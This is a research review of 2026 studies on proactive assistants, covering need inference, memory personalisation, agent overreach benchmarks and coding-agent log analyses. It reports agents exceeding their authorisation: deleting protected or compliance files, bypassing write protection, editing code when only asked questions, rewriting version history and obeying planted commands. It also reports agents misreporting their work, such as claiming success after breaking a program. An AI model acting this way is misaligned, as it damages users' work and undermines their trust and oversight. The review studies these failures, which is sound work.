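When a user says that a task is finished, the natural reply is a friendly sign-off. Harfi and colleagues classified 1,079 recovery failures by eight models. In 44% of them the model gave a generic closing, and in 45% it repeated work the user already had. Forgetting does not seem to be the main problem, since 15 of the 16 models tested showed no clear sign of lower pass rates when the relevant detail was further back in the conversation.

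The researchers conclude that models could do better but don't follow up by default. To test whether people want this follow-up, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring criteria and had it rewrite its recovery replies. Eight raters preferred the new replies in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. However, the criteria were specific to each conversation, so they may have revealed the need to the model as well as encouraging it to mention the need. The raters also had to choose the reply that was "more helpful and proactive", which favours replies that add something, and they were reading other people's conversations.

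Standard benchmarks predicted recovery scores poorly. Across the 16 models, scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following had an average correlation of 0.80 with emergent scores, 0.86 with critical scores and 0.51 with recovery scores, where 1 is a perfect match. Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.5 on one coding benchmark, 89.6% to 85.0%, but passed only a fifth as many recovery moments. This suggests that following up depends partly on habits learned in training. But 14 of the models scored below 20% on recovery, and noise can easily obscure small differences between low scores, which may also weaken the correlation.

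The size of GPT-5.5's lead depended on the judge. On a sample of 50 conversations, with partial passes counted as half, GPT-5.5 led the next model on recovery by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4, the original judge, did the scoring. The lead shrank to 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 came first each time, but GPT-5.4 may have favoured a model from its own family.

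### Looking up what the user probably wants to know

In ProactBench, the clues are in the conversation, whereas *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies needs that an agent can meet only by looking something up. Someone who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" may really want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. In the paper's simulated town, anyone can see where a character is, but the agent must use a tool to check whether that character is busy.

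Before using any tools, AURA estimates how far a literal answer would fall short of what the user wants, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap score sets the maximum number of lookups, from none below 0.2 to three at 0.6 or above. The question about Lin Wei scores 0.6, but AURA stops after two lookups, once it finds that she is busy and can say so in its answer.

AURA scored 0.804 out of 1 for meeting hidden needs in a test of 100 questions, with GPT-4o-mini as both the agent and the judge. An agent with the same tools but no gap score got 0.733, and one that used only the visible scene got 0.223. AURA's advantage was largest on questions about whether someone was available, but it did worse than the simpler agent on questions about a character's unspoken goals.

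A simpler version of AURA that used the gap score only to limit the number of lookups outperformed the full system, scoring 0.827. AURA also tended to help less when the gap score was higher. The gap score therefore seems useful for deciding whether to look anything up, but not for estimating how much a lookup will help.

When eight people compared AURA with the agent without a gap score, they rated AURA lower on factual accuracy and showed no clear preference on the other three measures. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their main score rewards an answer for covering the hidden need but doesn't penalise unsupported material around it. An agent can therefore appear to understand users better partly because its answers are longer.

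Looking up less also has benefits. On ordinary factual questions, AURA averaged 1.4 lookups with an accuracy of 0.696, compared with eight lookups and 0.766 for an agent that used every available tool. But on 30 questions designed to test privacy, AURA never used a forbidden tool, while a standard tool-using agent used one 25.6% of the time.

### Asking now for something needed later

An agent that works for the same person over many sessions may need to ask for information long before it becomes relevant. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, give the example of a user who avoids crowded or loud events but never says so. While the user is offline, the agent accepts an invitation to a crowded event. It could have avoided this by asking about the user's preferences while helping with an earlier event.

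The researchers created 20 fictional users with 284 hidden preferences in total. Each agent first helped a user with everyday tasks over an average of 28 sessions, during which it could ask about lasting preferences. The user then went offline, and the agent faced one new task for each preference. Ordinary code checked whether the agent's first relevant decision respected the preference.

By default, the eight agents succeeded on 15.0% to 23.7% of the new tasks. When the researchers told them the relevant preference, they succeeded on 82.5% to 96.7%. The agents could evidently use the information but rarely obtained it. Telling them they could ask about lasting preferences, or requiring one such question per session, closed at most 15.5% of the gap between the two success rates.

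Requiring the agents to ask questions helped little because they didn't know what to ask. Seven of the eight complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden preference. A typical user would have had to answer about 28 questions for the agent to learn roughly two of 14 preferences. An agent could ask about hundreds of possible preferences, and it's hard to tell from an ordinary task which ones will matter later.

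The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers built the test. They chose preferences that a sensible agent would not assume, and kept a task only if an uninformed agent usually failed it and an informed one usually passed. They define the value of a policy for asking questions, *π*, as

*V*(*π*) = E[*U*] − *C*(*π*),

where *U* is how well the agent does on future tasks and *C* is the burden of its questions. Their main score measures only success on the future tasks. They report the number of questions separately, and warn that an agent trained to collect preferences could ask intrusive questions or keep more personal information than users expect.

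### Inferring goals from a plan

Users may also leave out a goal because they assume the agent already has it. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) give the example of a user who asks a banking assistant to pay the rent. The user expects the assistant to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from the user's current account and overdraws it.

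The researchers tested a more abstract version of this problem with 500 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and removed one to five goals from each. The model received the remaining goals, a description of the situation, the user's mistaken beliefs about it and the plan the user expected. For example, it might be told only to put block 5 on block 1, although the plan also puts block 3 on block 4. The model had to work out which results of the plan the user wanted.

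The models were fairly small and had downloadable weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, found 44% to 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle. None of the models asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence about their behaviour in conversation because their instructions were to name the goals.

An answer counted as correct only if it contained every goal and no extra ones. This makes the test stricter than ProactBench, which does not penalize extra suggestions if a reply meets the criteria. In 17% of its answers, Gemma 4 26B added goals the user did not have, and Qwen did so in 11%.

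The researchers then had each model ask questions of another language model, which played the user. With the wording otherwise unchanged, Gemma's share of fully correct answers on the block puzzles rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's share on a puzzle about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37%. The share of answers with extra goals rose to 33% for Gemma and 36% for Qwen. The simulated user sometimes gave false or confusing replies, which may explain part of this. Still, the result suggests that learning more about a user can lead a model to infer too much as well as too little.

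### What memory adds and what it drags in

Many assistants use earlier conversations to infer what a user wants. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save facts and preferences as short notes. A common design adds these notes to the model's instructions at the start of every new conversation. The model then has to decide which notes matter. A note that the user is vegetarian should affect a recipe but not most other requests.

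Agents did much better when Wu, Zou and colleagues gave them the one preference they needed. PersistBench tests whether models can find and use such information among other saved facts. On 100 requests where memory should help, the median failure rate across 18 models was 16.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2% of the time.

Models were much worse at ignoring memories that should not affect the answer. On 200 requests with irrelevant memories, the median failure rate was 53%, with models ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. A common mistake was applying the user's characteristics to someone else in the question. On another 200 requests, where a saved belief could bias an answer that should be objective, the median failure rate was 97.8%.

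These rates do not measure how often memory causes problems in everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, and counted a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. But the memories did contribute to the irrelevant answers. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between test cases, failures fell by a factor of two to twelve.

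Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested whether models can tell when a saved preference suits the task. A user may enjoy jokes and emojis in casual chat but would not want them in a formal letter. In one failure, a model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" The researchers combined ten user profiles with 39 formal writing tasks and measured how often models applied suitable and unsuitable preferences. They also tried prompting models to use only suitable preferences.

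| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Same, with prompt | Suitable preferences applied | Same, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The prompt removed most of the errors for two of these models and about half for the third, with little loss of useful personalisation. Much of the misuse may therefore depend on how a product introduces saved preferences to the model. Yoon and colleagues emphasise, however, that the prompt did not solve the problem. They included only clear cases, so the results are less informative about situations where people would disagree, such as a joke in an email to a friendly manager.

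Some products search the saved text and give the model only what seems relevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested four such memory systems on 1,700 questions designed to reveal excessive personalisation. Models scored 26% to 61% lower with these systems than without memory. The systems often retrieved memories even when none were relevant.

Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model without memory has no personal details to misuse. Models with memory were also more likely to accept false statements, which is a more meaningful result. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting factual errors fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. Most of the models in this test are old by late-2026 standards.

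Filtering memories more strictly also excludes useful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories worded very similarly to the request, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, but failures on requests where memory should have helped rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories instead, the first kind of failure fell from 50% to 31% and the second rose from 19% to 27%. A useful memory may share few words with the request, so similar wording is a poor guide to relevance.

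### Who decides which needs are real

In most of these tests, the author or a model decides in advance what the user needs, so real users might not have that need. Human checks do not fully remove this problem. In ProactBench, people gave the same grade as the judge on 29 of 45 replies and were within one grade on 42. But they were applying the same written criteria as the judge, so their agreement shows only that the judge can apply those criteria.

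Some ProactBench verdicts are debatable. In one conversation, a user said, "I'm calling this solved." GPT-5.5 congratulated the user and signed off, and the judge failed it for not adding a next step. A real user might have been happy with that reply. A model must add something at every recovery moment to pass, so the test cannot reward it for recognising that the user has had enough. Harfi and colleagues say that ProactBench should not be a universal training target, because attitudes to unsolicited advice vary between cultures and situations.

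A score that counts only missed opportunities can also hide unwanted help. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a paper on assistants that listen to conversations, distinguishes such scores from those that count false alarms. Suppose a user has three unstated needs. An assistant that meets them all with three suggestions and one that meets them all with 30 both miss nothing, but the second raises 27 false alarms.

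The form of the help also matters. *HALO* (2026), which collects people's verdicts on unrequested help, notes that the same facts can justify a reminder without permitting a purchase. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of hidden needs across several work sessions, warns that an agent that infers too much may act beyond the user's intent. Noticing a need is therefore a separate skill from staying within what the user has authorised, and a high score for one is not evidence of the other.

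A fairer test would include cases where the best response is to add nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends measuring how much better off users are when an assistant intervenes than when it stays silent. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) argues that developers should also report how often their systems say nothing.

*Omni-Life* (November 2026) tests whether assistants that follow live video speak only when they should. It has 290 videos in which the assistant should speak at particular moments and 110 in which it should stay silent throughout. To get full marks on a video of the first kind, the assistant must give every expected response and no others. The test also counts how many times per minute the assistant starts speaking when it should be waiting.

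## Tests of whether agents do more than was asked

An agent that notices an unstated need may act on it without permission. To test for this overreach, researchers give an agent a harmless task that it can finish using only authorised actions, leave it able to take other actions, and record what it does. Most coding benchmarks miss overreach because they check only whether the requested result is right, so an agent can pass even if it also deletes something it should have left alone.

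### Stated limits and inferred limits

Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios for coding agents and used them to test four products in about 7,500 runs: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. Each scenario contains traps, which are actions outside the scope of the request that an agent might take. In one scenario, the agent must clean up an unfamiliar directory. A cautious agent would remove only temporary files, a less careful one would also delete an old database file, and an overeager one would delete two whole folders. The researchers scripted all three styles and kept a scenario only if the overeager script triggered traps that the cautious one avoided. Ordinary code, rather than a model, then checked what the real agents had done.

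The researchers also had to decide whether the prompt should state the agent's scope, which real users rarely do. To measure the effect of stating it, they ran 76 pilot scenarios both with and without a statement of what the user had consented to. The table shows how often Claude Code overreached with each of three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
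| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With GLM-4.6, removing the statement of scope raised the number of scenarios with overreach from 0 to 13. The agent could evidently stay within limits it was given, but it did not reliably infer limits that were left unstated. A test that always stated the scope would have missed this combination's overreach.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied four other features, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of scenarios that said nothing about scope, 12.2% of those with a hint in a project file, and 11.8% of those that said explicitly what was out of scope. The 2.6-point difference between the first and last rates could easily be chance. The researchers picked the pilot scenarios by hand and treat the pilot result as an upper bound for sensitive cases. Rerunning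 the pilot with a different random seed also changed MiniMax-M2.7's rate without a stated scope from 21.1% to 6.6%.

Explicit limits do not always work either. In one run of the clean-up task, the prompt specified what was out of scope, and a file in one of the folders was marked "do not delete". OpenHands, running GLM-4.6, deleted that file and a database file the company needed for compliance.

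A precise rule had a larger effect in Lim and Neo's test. Without the rule, models bypassed a file's write protection in 87 to 94 of 100 cases. With a written rule against this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did it, and Kimi K3 did it in 13 cases. Without the rule, an agent might have mistaken the block for a fault. These results fit those from AM-BENCH, where agents usually broke constraints only when the request left them out.

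### Differences between harnesses

Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in all four products, which shows how much overreach varies with the harness.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The paper describes OpenHands as a harness that asks before continuing and the other three as permissive, and it concludes that the harness matters more than the model. OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks than the others, so its low rates did not come from doing less work.

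However, the researchers switched off interactive confirmation, including in OpenHands, according to the paper's appendix, so the experiment did not test approval prompts. OpenHands' low rates must have another cause, such as its built-in instructions or tools, and the experiment cannot show which.

The highest figure in the table, for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, should also be read with caution. The paper reports 14 critical violations but also reports that 8.8% of runs contained at least one, which is possible only if there were about 160 runs or fewer, rather than the 500 stated. The gap between this combination and OpenHands would still be large.

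In a later test with newer models and a wider range of tasks, OpenHands took unauthorised actions about as often as other harnesses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, recorded such actions in 18.1% of runs with OpenHands, 19.6% with Anthropic's agent software and 19.7% with OpenAI's. A harness that seems cautious on one set of tasks may not be cautious in general.

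Neither study measured how well approval prompts work with real users.

### Questions that agents treat as instructions

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so Lim and Neo made their tests more realistic by using 100 real, public coding sessions from 41 projects. They cut each session partway through. Three models each took over as the agent in all 100 sessions under three scenarios, giving 900 cases in total, while another model wrote the user's next messages and the results of the agent's commands. Model judges scored only what happened after the cut.

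To check the realism, the researchers had a model judge compare each transcript with a real session from a separate set and choose the more realistic one. The judge chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, the original sessions they continued 43% of the time, and scenarios invented entirely by a model only 29% of the time. None of the three models said outright that it was in a test, though five of the 900 cases contained a remark that might have meant this.

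In one scenario, the user asked questions, such as how to deploy the program or why part of it was slow, but never asked for a change. The agent's instructions were to "make the smallest change that correctly accomplishes the user's request". Even so, Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

In the case with the highest overreach score, the user asks Kimi K3 two questions about a program it has been working on: why the program uses a "silent fallback" (continuing after a failure without reporting it) instead of stopping, and whether this would repeat an earlier step and create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 replies that the user is right on both counts and says "Let me fix both files". It then edits three files and adds a change the user never mentioned.

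The questions do sound like complaints, and many developers who point out a bug want it fixed. But this user may have wanted to hear the reason for the design first, or to choose between possible fixes. Kimi K3 could have answered the questions and offered to make the change, which would have suited either kind of user, though it would have taken one more message. A developer can usually undo edits like these, but only after noticing all of them, including the one unrelated to the questions.

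In another case, a user asked Kimi K3 whether there was a better way to handle a build process. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was a question but that it "might be inviting a solution". It concluded that the user wanted an explanation and possibly the work as well, and it edited the file. When a user asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible something was, it replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already implemented it.

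Most cases were much milder. A second judge scored every case from 1 to 10 for how far the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and about 70% scored 1. The averages across all three scenarios were 1.53 for Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra. This judge seems to have been more lenient than the ones that looked for a specific behaviour. Those judges flagged Kimi K3 in at least 118 of its 300 cases, but this judge scored only about 90 of the 300 above 1.

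People may also disagree about what counts as doing more than was asked. A human reviewer checked ten of the question-only cases and agreed with the judge on seven. The reviewer did not count the other three, in which the agent had edited only comments, documents or notes. Lim and Neo kept the judge's verdicts because their written criteria count any edit. Applying the reviewer's view to the whole scenario would leave only about 55% of the flagged cases, though an estimate from ten cases is very rough. A developer who asks a question may not mind, or even notice, if the agent also corrects a comment.

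The comparison between models has other weaknesses. All the sessions began with Claude as the agent, so the three models were continuing another model's work. DeepSeek V4 Flash played the user and judged the results, which may have affected the scores of its relative, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3's lead is easier to trust because its developer, Moonshot, has reported that the model can be excessively proactive.

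### Ordinary pressures and malicious instructions

An agent can overreach without causing damage. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but also archives several threads and deletes a few emails. The deleted emails were all promotions, so Emily loses nothing important, but the agent made decisions for her when she had asked only for suggestions.

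To test for this, the researchers describe each task with what they call an authorisation contract,

*A* = (*I*, *C*, *O*),

where *I* is the user's instruction, *C* is a list of results that would complete the task and *O* is a list of actions outside the authorisation. In Emily's case, *C* would include a list of suggestions and *O* would include deleting a message. A model judge checks *C* and *O* separately, so an agent can complete the task and exceed its authorisation in the same run. It does not matter whether the action causes harm.

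The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks. They ran each task once with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate for each combination ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

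Each task contains something that might push the agent beyond its authorisation. Most of these pressures are ordinary:

- an instruction that states a goal but not where to stop;
- an old instruction that no longer applies but seems to;
- a tempting item next to the ones the task covers;
- a shortcut that is easier than the permitted route;
- someone without authority who says that the action is fine.

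Some pressures on an agent are ordinary, and others are malicious, such as a forged approval or a planted message that orders the agent to do something. Researchers compared the two kinds using 87 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair had the same setting and stakes but a different pressure. Agents took unauthorised actions more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious ones.

| Pressure | All models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM 5.3 |
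|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.5% | 18.4% | 25.1% | 21.6% | 28.7% |
| Malicious | 17.6% | 11.7% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 24.9% |

The difference was statistically significant overall and for every model except GLM 5.3. This may be because planted commands look out of place and developers train models to resist them, whereas ordinary pressure looks like part of the job. The result does not show that attacks are a minor problem, because a determined attacker could adapt the message until it worked, which the test did not attempt.

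The overall rate of 19.2% also mixes overreach with successful attacks. The pressure was malicious in 118 of the 286 tasks, and the rate includes runs in which the agent obeyed a planted command.

Agents showed little sign of being more careful when more was at stake. The test used 91 pairs of tasks in which the unauthorised action would do direct harm in one version but not in the other. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs of the harmful version and 20.8% of runs of the other, which was not a significant difference. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more cautious in the harmful version. If agents weighed the likely damage as decision theory recommends, the gap should have been larger.

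Combinations that completed more tasks were no better or worse at staying within their authorisation. The rate was also almost the same at low and high reasoning effort, at 19.3% and 19.1%. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a quarterly target in its workspace, but it searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

Agents that asked the user something before completing the task took unauthorised actions in 14.0% of runs, and the rest did so in 21.6%. This does not prove that asking prevented unauthorised actions. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both contacted the user and took an unauthorised action, it made contact only after the first such action. The simulated user was also set up to refuse anything outside the authorisation, which a real user might not do.

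Behaviour also varied between attempts. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness, and in 24.3% of these sets of three runs the agent exceeded its authorisation at least once. An agent that handles a job properly once may therefore not do so the next time.

A human reviewer agreed with the judge's verdict on authorisation in 97 of 100 runs. In one disputed run, a performer asked the agent to send a booking agent some show dates, and it also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The reviewer thought this went beyond "dates", but the judge treated it as useful context, as many performers probably would.

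### Harmless additions and damaging ones

The test by Zhang and colleagues uses pressures meant to tempt the agent. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for unrequested changes in routine programming jobs, such as completing one function, moving a function to another file, or running or testing code. The test contains about 7,400 tasks from 115 real projects, and the researchers ran each agent on a sample of them. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen coding model, all old by late-2026 standards.

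The paper reports that agents failed to read exactly the files they needed in as many as 98.5% of runs, but most of these failures came from reading too little, so the figure is not a rate of overreach. The table shows the measures that are closer to overreach, each with its highest rate for any combination of agent and model.

| Unrequested change | Task | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a function's description | Complete a function | 59.3% |
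| Left a new file behind | Run or test a function | 79.0% |
| Changed an existing file | Run or test a function | 30.0% |
| Deleted an existing file | Run or test a function | 3.5% |
| Altered the wider software setup | Run or test a function | 53.0% |

The first two are usually trivial. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly filled in a missing function but also reworded the note explaining what it does. In another, Qwen completed a function, wrote an extra test file to check its work and left the file in the project. Someone who asked only for the function might find the file untidy, or might be glad of the test. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 had the 79% rate for leftover files, but half the tasks behind that figure required testing something, and writing a test file is a natural way to do that.

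Other changes did damage. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked only to run one function in a text-summarising program. It overwrote one of the program's source files with dummy content, ran the function, then deleted the file while cleaning up. This would have left the user with a broken program, but the model reported success. In another run, the same model was asked to complete a single function. It did so, but also installed software, edited a test file and changed the project's version history.

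Some of the deletions the researchers counted were mistakes about which file to delete. When one task asked agents to find and delete a file that did not belong in a folder, GPT-5 in the smolagents harness deleted other files in 92% of runs. Agents rarely deleted anything on tasks that did not call for deletion.

The 53% figure for altering the software setup (OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash) is the least certain in the table because it relies on a model judge to classify changes as unnecessary. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample, but violations were so rare in that sample that a judge that never flagged anything would also have scored well. After correcting for chance, the agreement was no better than guessing. The file measures are more reliable because software compared the project before and after each run.

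Do and colleagues also tested whether it would help to give Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of general written rules, including one to limit all changes to what the task required. In OpenHands, the share of runs with unrequested changes to existing files fell from 15.2% to 10.7%, and the share with changes to the software setup fell from 26.2% to 17.6%. In smolagents, changes to existing files barely fell and changes to the setup became slightly more common. The average across all eleven measures, which include syntax errors and unfinished tasks, hardly changed in either harness.

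These rules were much vaguer than the one Lim and Neo tested, which prohibited edits to a certain kind of file. An agent told to change only what is necessary still has to judge what is necessary. This may explain the weaker effect, although the two tests also used different models and tasks.

Changing the tools worked better. When the researchers selected rules for each task and added specialised tools, such as one that can edit only the body of a single function, the average rate of misbehaviour fell from 12.8% to 6.1% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 12.3% in OpenHands. The OpenHands agent still had its general file editor, so it could still make unrequested changes.

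### Why the rates cannot be compared

Comparing the figures from these four tests is not a reliable way to rank agents or estimate how common overreach is.

| Test | Tasks | What counts | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Scenarios with traps | Triggering any trap | 0.2% to 27.7% |
| Lim and Neo, questions only | Continued real sessions | Any change to a file | 6% to 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tasks based on reported cases | Any action on a list | 10.5% to 26.6% |
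| Do and colleagues | Routine programming jobs | Separate measures for each kind of change | 0% to 79% for leftover files |

The tests differ in which actions they count as overreach. If an agent corrects a comment while answering a question, Lim and Neo count the correction. Zhang and colleagues would count it only if they had listed it in advance, so their test misses any overreach they did not foresee. The test by Qu and colleagues can flag agents that did not overreach. Two people reviewed 50 of its runs and confirmed 19 of the 25 that the software had flagged. Most of the disputed verdicts came from one type of scenario, where the check could flag an agent even when the folder being inspected was empty.

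The rates also depend on how much opportunity the agent has to overreach. Across Lim and Neo's three scenarios, the same models overreached in anywhere from 1 to 94 out of 100 cases. In the scenario with the lowest numbers, some agents never came across the intended temptation, so a low rate there is not good evidence of restraint.

Comparisons within a test are more useful, such as the same model with and without a written rule, or the same task under two kinds of pressure. Even these are weak evidence of how often agents overreach in everyday work, because three of the four tests deliberately create situations in which an agent might go too far. Researchers would need logs of real use to measure how often such situations arise.

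## What logs of real use show

Logs of real use contain requests people made for their own purposes, rather than requests researchers wrote for a test. But a log rarely contains a full statement of what the user wanted, so researchers have to infer the rest from what the user did next. Users who interrupt an assistant, correct it or repeat a request probably didn't get what they wanted, but it is harder to tell when they say nothing.

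### Breakdowns that developers objected to

The most detailed evidence on misread requests comes from programming. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, drawn from 1,639 public software projects. About 60% of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on a command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks.

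GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded a breakdown only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected, with quotations as evidence. This produced 29,896 candidates, and a second pass by the same model removed those that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. Annotators also looked for missed breakdowns in 30 sessions and rated the method's completeness at an average of 1.77 out of 2.

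The model then labelled each breakdown by what went wrong and why. On a sample of 100, it matched the researchers' agreed labels 84% of the time for what went wrong and 72% for the cause. People also found causes hard to label, as two researchers working separately chose the same one only 65% of the time.

| What went wrong | Share of breakdowns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | Kept asking for confirmation after being told not to |
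| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Built the wrong kind of page navigation |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Said a feature was complete just before it failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed old settings for errors in the code |
| Overreached | 10.20% | Changed a presentation when asked a question about it |
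| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | Used syntax that the system did not support |

The shares are percentages of breakdowns, not of sessions, and they add up to more than 100% because a breakdown can have more than one label. The 10.20% for overreach is about 1,640 cases. Several cases can come from the same session, so the study found overreach in at most 8% of sessions. The same calculation gives at most 21% for misreadings. These figures are not comparable with the rates in controlled tests, which also count cases that no user has noticed.

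In 44.10% of the misreadings, the request was underspecified, and the agent typically filled the gap with something plausible. One developer asked "could we paginate?" about a page of popular memes. The agent made the page load more items as the reader scrolled, and described this as pagination. The developer, who had apparently expected page controls, then asked how to get to the next page. The agent had partly stated its assumption by mentioning that it was making the page scrollable, but the developer was still confused. A short question about which kind of navigation the developer wanted would probably have prevented the confusion.

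### When a misreading leads to overreach

In 39.29% of overreach cases, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted, while only about 15% of misreadings involved overreach. The two problems occurred in the same session 1.39 times as often as expected by chance, the strongest link between any two kinds of breakdown.

Tang and colleagues describe two common ways agents overreach. In one, the agent treats a question as permission to change the code, as some models did in Lim and Neo's tests. In the other, it takes a narrow task as a reason to restructure or add to the project.

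In one case of the first pattern, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the proportions of the whole document to 4:3, which it wrongly called portrait. The developer actually wanted every slide in wide landscape format. The agent had misread the developer's preference, and it had also overreached by making a change when it had only been asked a question. If it had only explained the cause, its misreading would have done no harm.

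The overreach category probably leaves out some unauthorised actions, because an agent that ignores an explicit limit may be counted only under broken instructions. One developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent replaced the system that held the user accounts, which the developer said destroyed existing users' data. Its next changes would have deleted the accounts again. The researchers classed this as a broken constraint, although they say the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible.

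### What breakdowns cost and how they changed

In 90.50% of breakdowns, the developer lost only time, effort or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. GPT-5.4 matched the researchers' severity labels only 64% of the time, so the line between wasted effort and minor damage is uncertain. Severe damage was also rare when the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8.

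When coding agents caused damage, it spread to systems outside the code they were working on in 7.82% of command-line cases, compared with 1.60% of editor cases. The agents and tasks also differed between the two settings, so the interface may not be the reason for the gap.

Only 9.33% of breakdowns had an outcome visible in the logs. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The study counts a breakdown only if the developer objected, so it would miss most mistakes that an agent fixed first, and the low self-correction rate does not show that agents rarely notice their own mistakes. Developers were most likely to repair the work themselves after overreach, which they did in 13.33% of resolved overreach cases, perhaps because pressing "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse.

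Breakdowns per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Violated instructions and false progress reports grew as a share of all breakdowns, while overreach fell as a share. The share of misreadings also fell overall, but not within editor or command-line sessions taken separately, so its fall probably reflects the growing use of command-line agents. That shift may also explain part of the drop in breakdowns per message, since command-line sessions had 0.051 per message and editor sessions had 0.132.

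### How often users interrupt and correct agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counts corrections more broadly. Its collection of coding sessions, first published in April 2026, had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects by September. Tang and colleagues used part of the April release, so the two studies are not independent.

A turn in this study is a user's message and the agent's work in response. Claude Code asked a clarifying question in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work afterwards in 45.7%. One user asked for an update to a project's introductory file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

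The amount of friction researchers find in logs depends heavily on what they count. Baumann and colleagues count bug reports as objections, along with messages in which users change their minds, such as by deciding to skip the tests after all, so their figure of 45.7% does not mean that Claude Code misunderstood nearly half of all requests. The small model that labelled the messages also agreed with people only 79% of the time on whether a message was an objection. Tang and colleagues counted only breakdowns that materially impeded the developer, and found about one for every 20 messages in command-line sessions.

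Claude Code can draw up a plan before it changes anything, and it uses a specific tool to leave this planning stage. That tool accounted for only 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls, but it was the last tool called before 14.7% of interruptions. Many users evidently read the plan and correct it before the agent starts work, which is when a stated assumption is most useful.

Baumann and colleagues also found that, by the September release, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in the saved version of the project. Developers deleted most of the rest, though agents also rewrote some of their own code. Developers may delete code because it is faulty, because they never asked for it, or because they only wanted to see an attempt, so the figure does not measure unrequested work.

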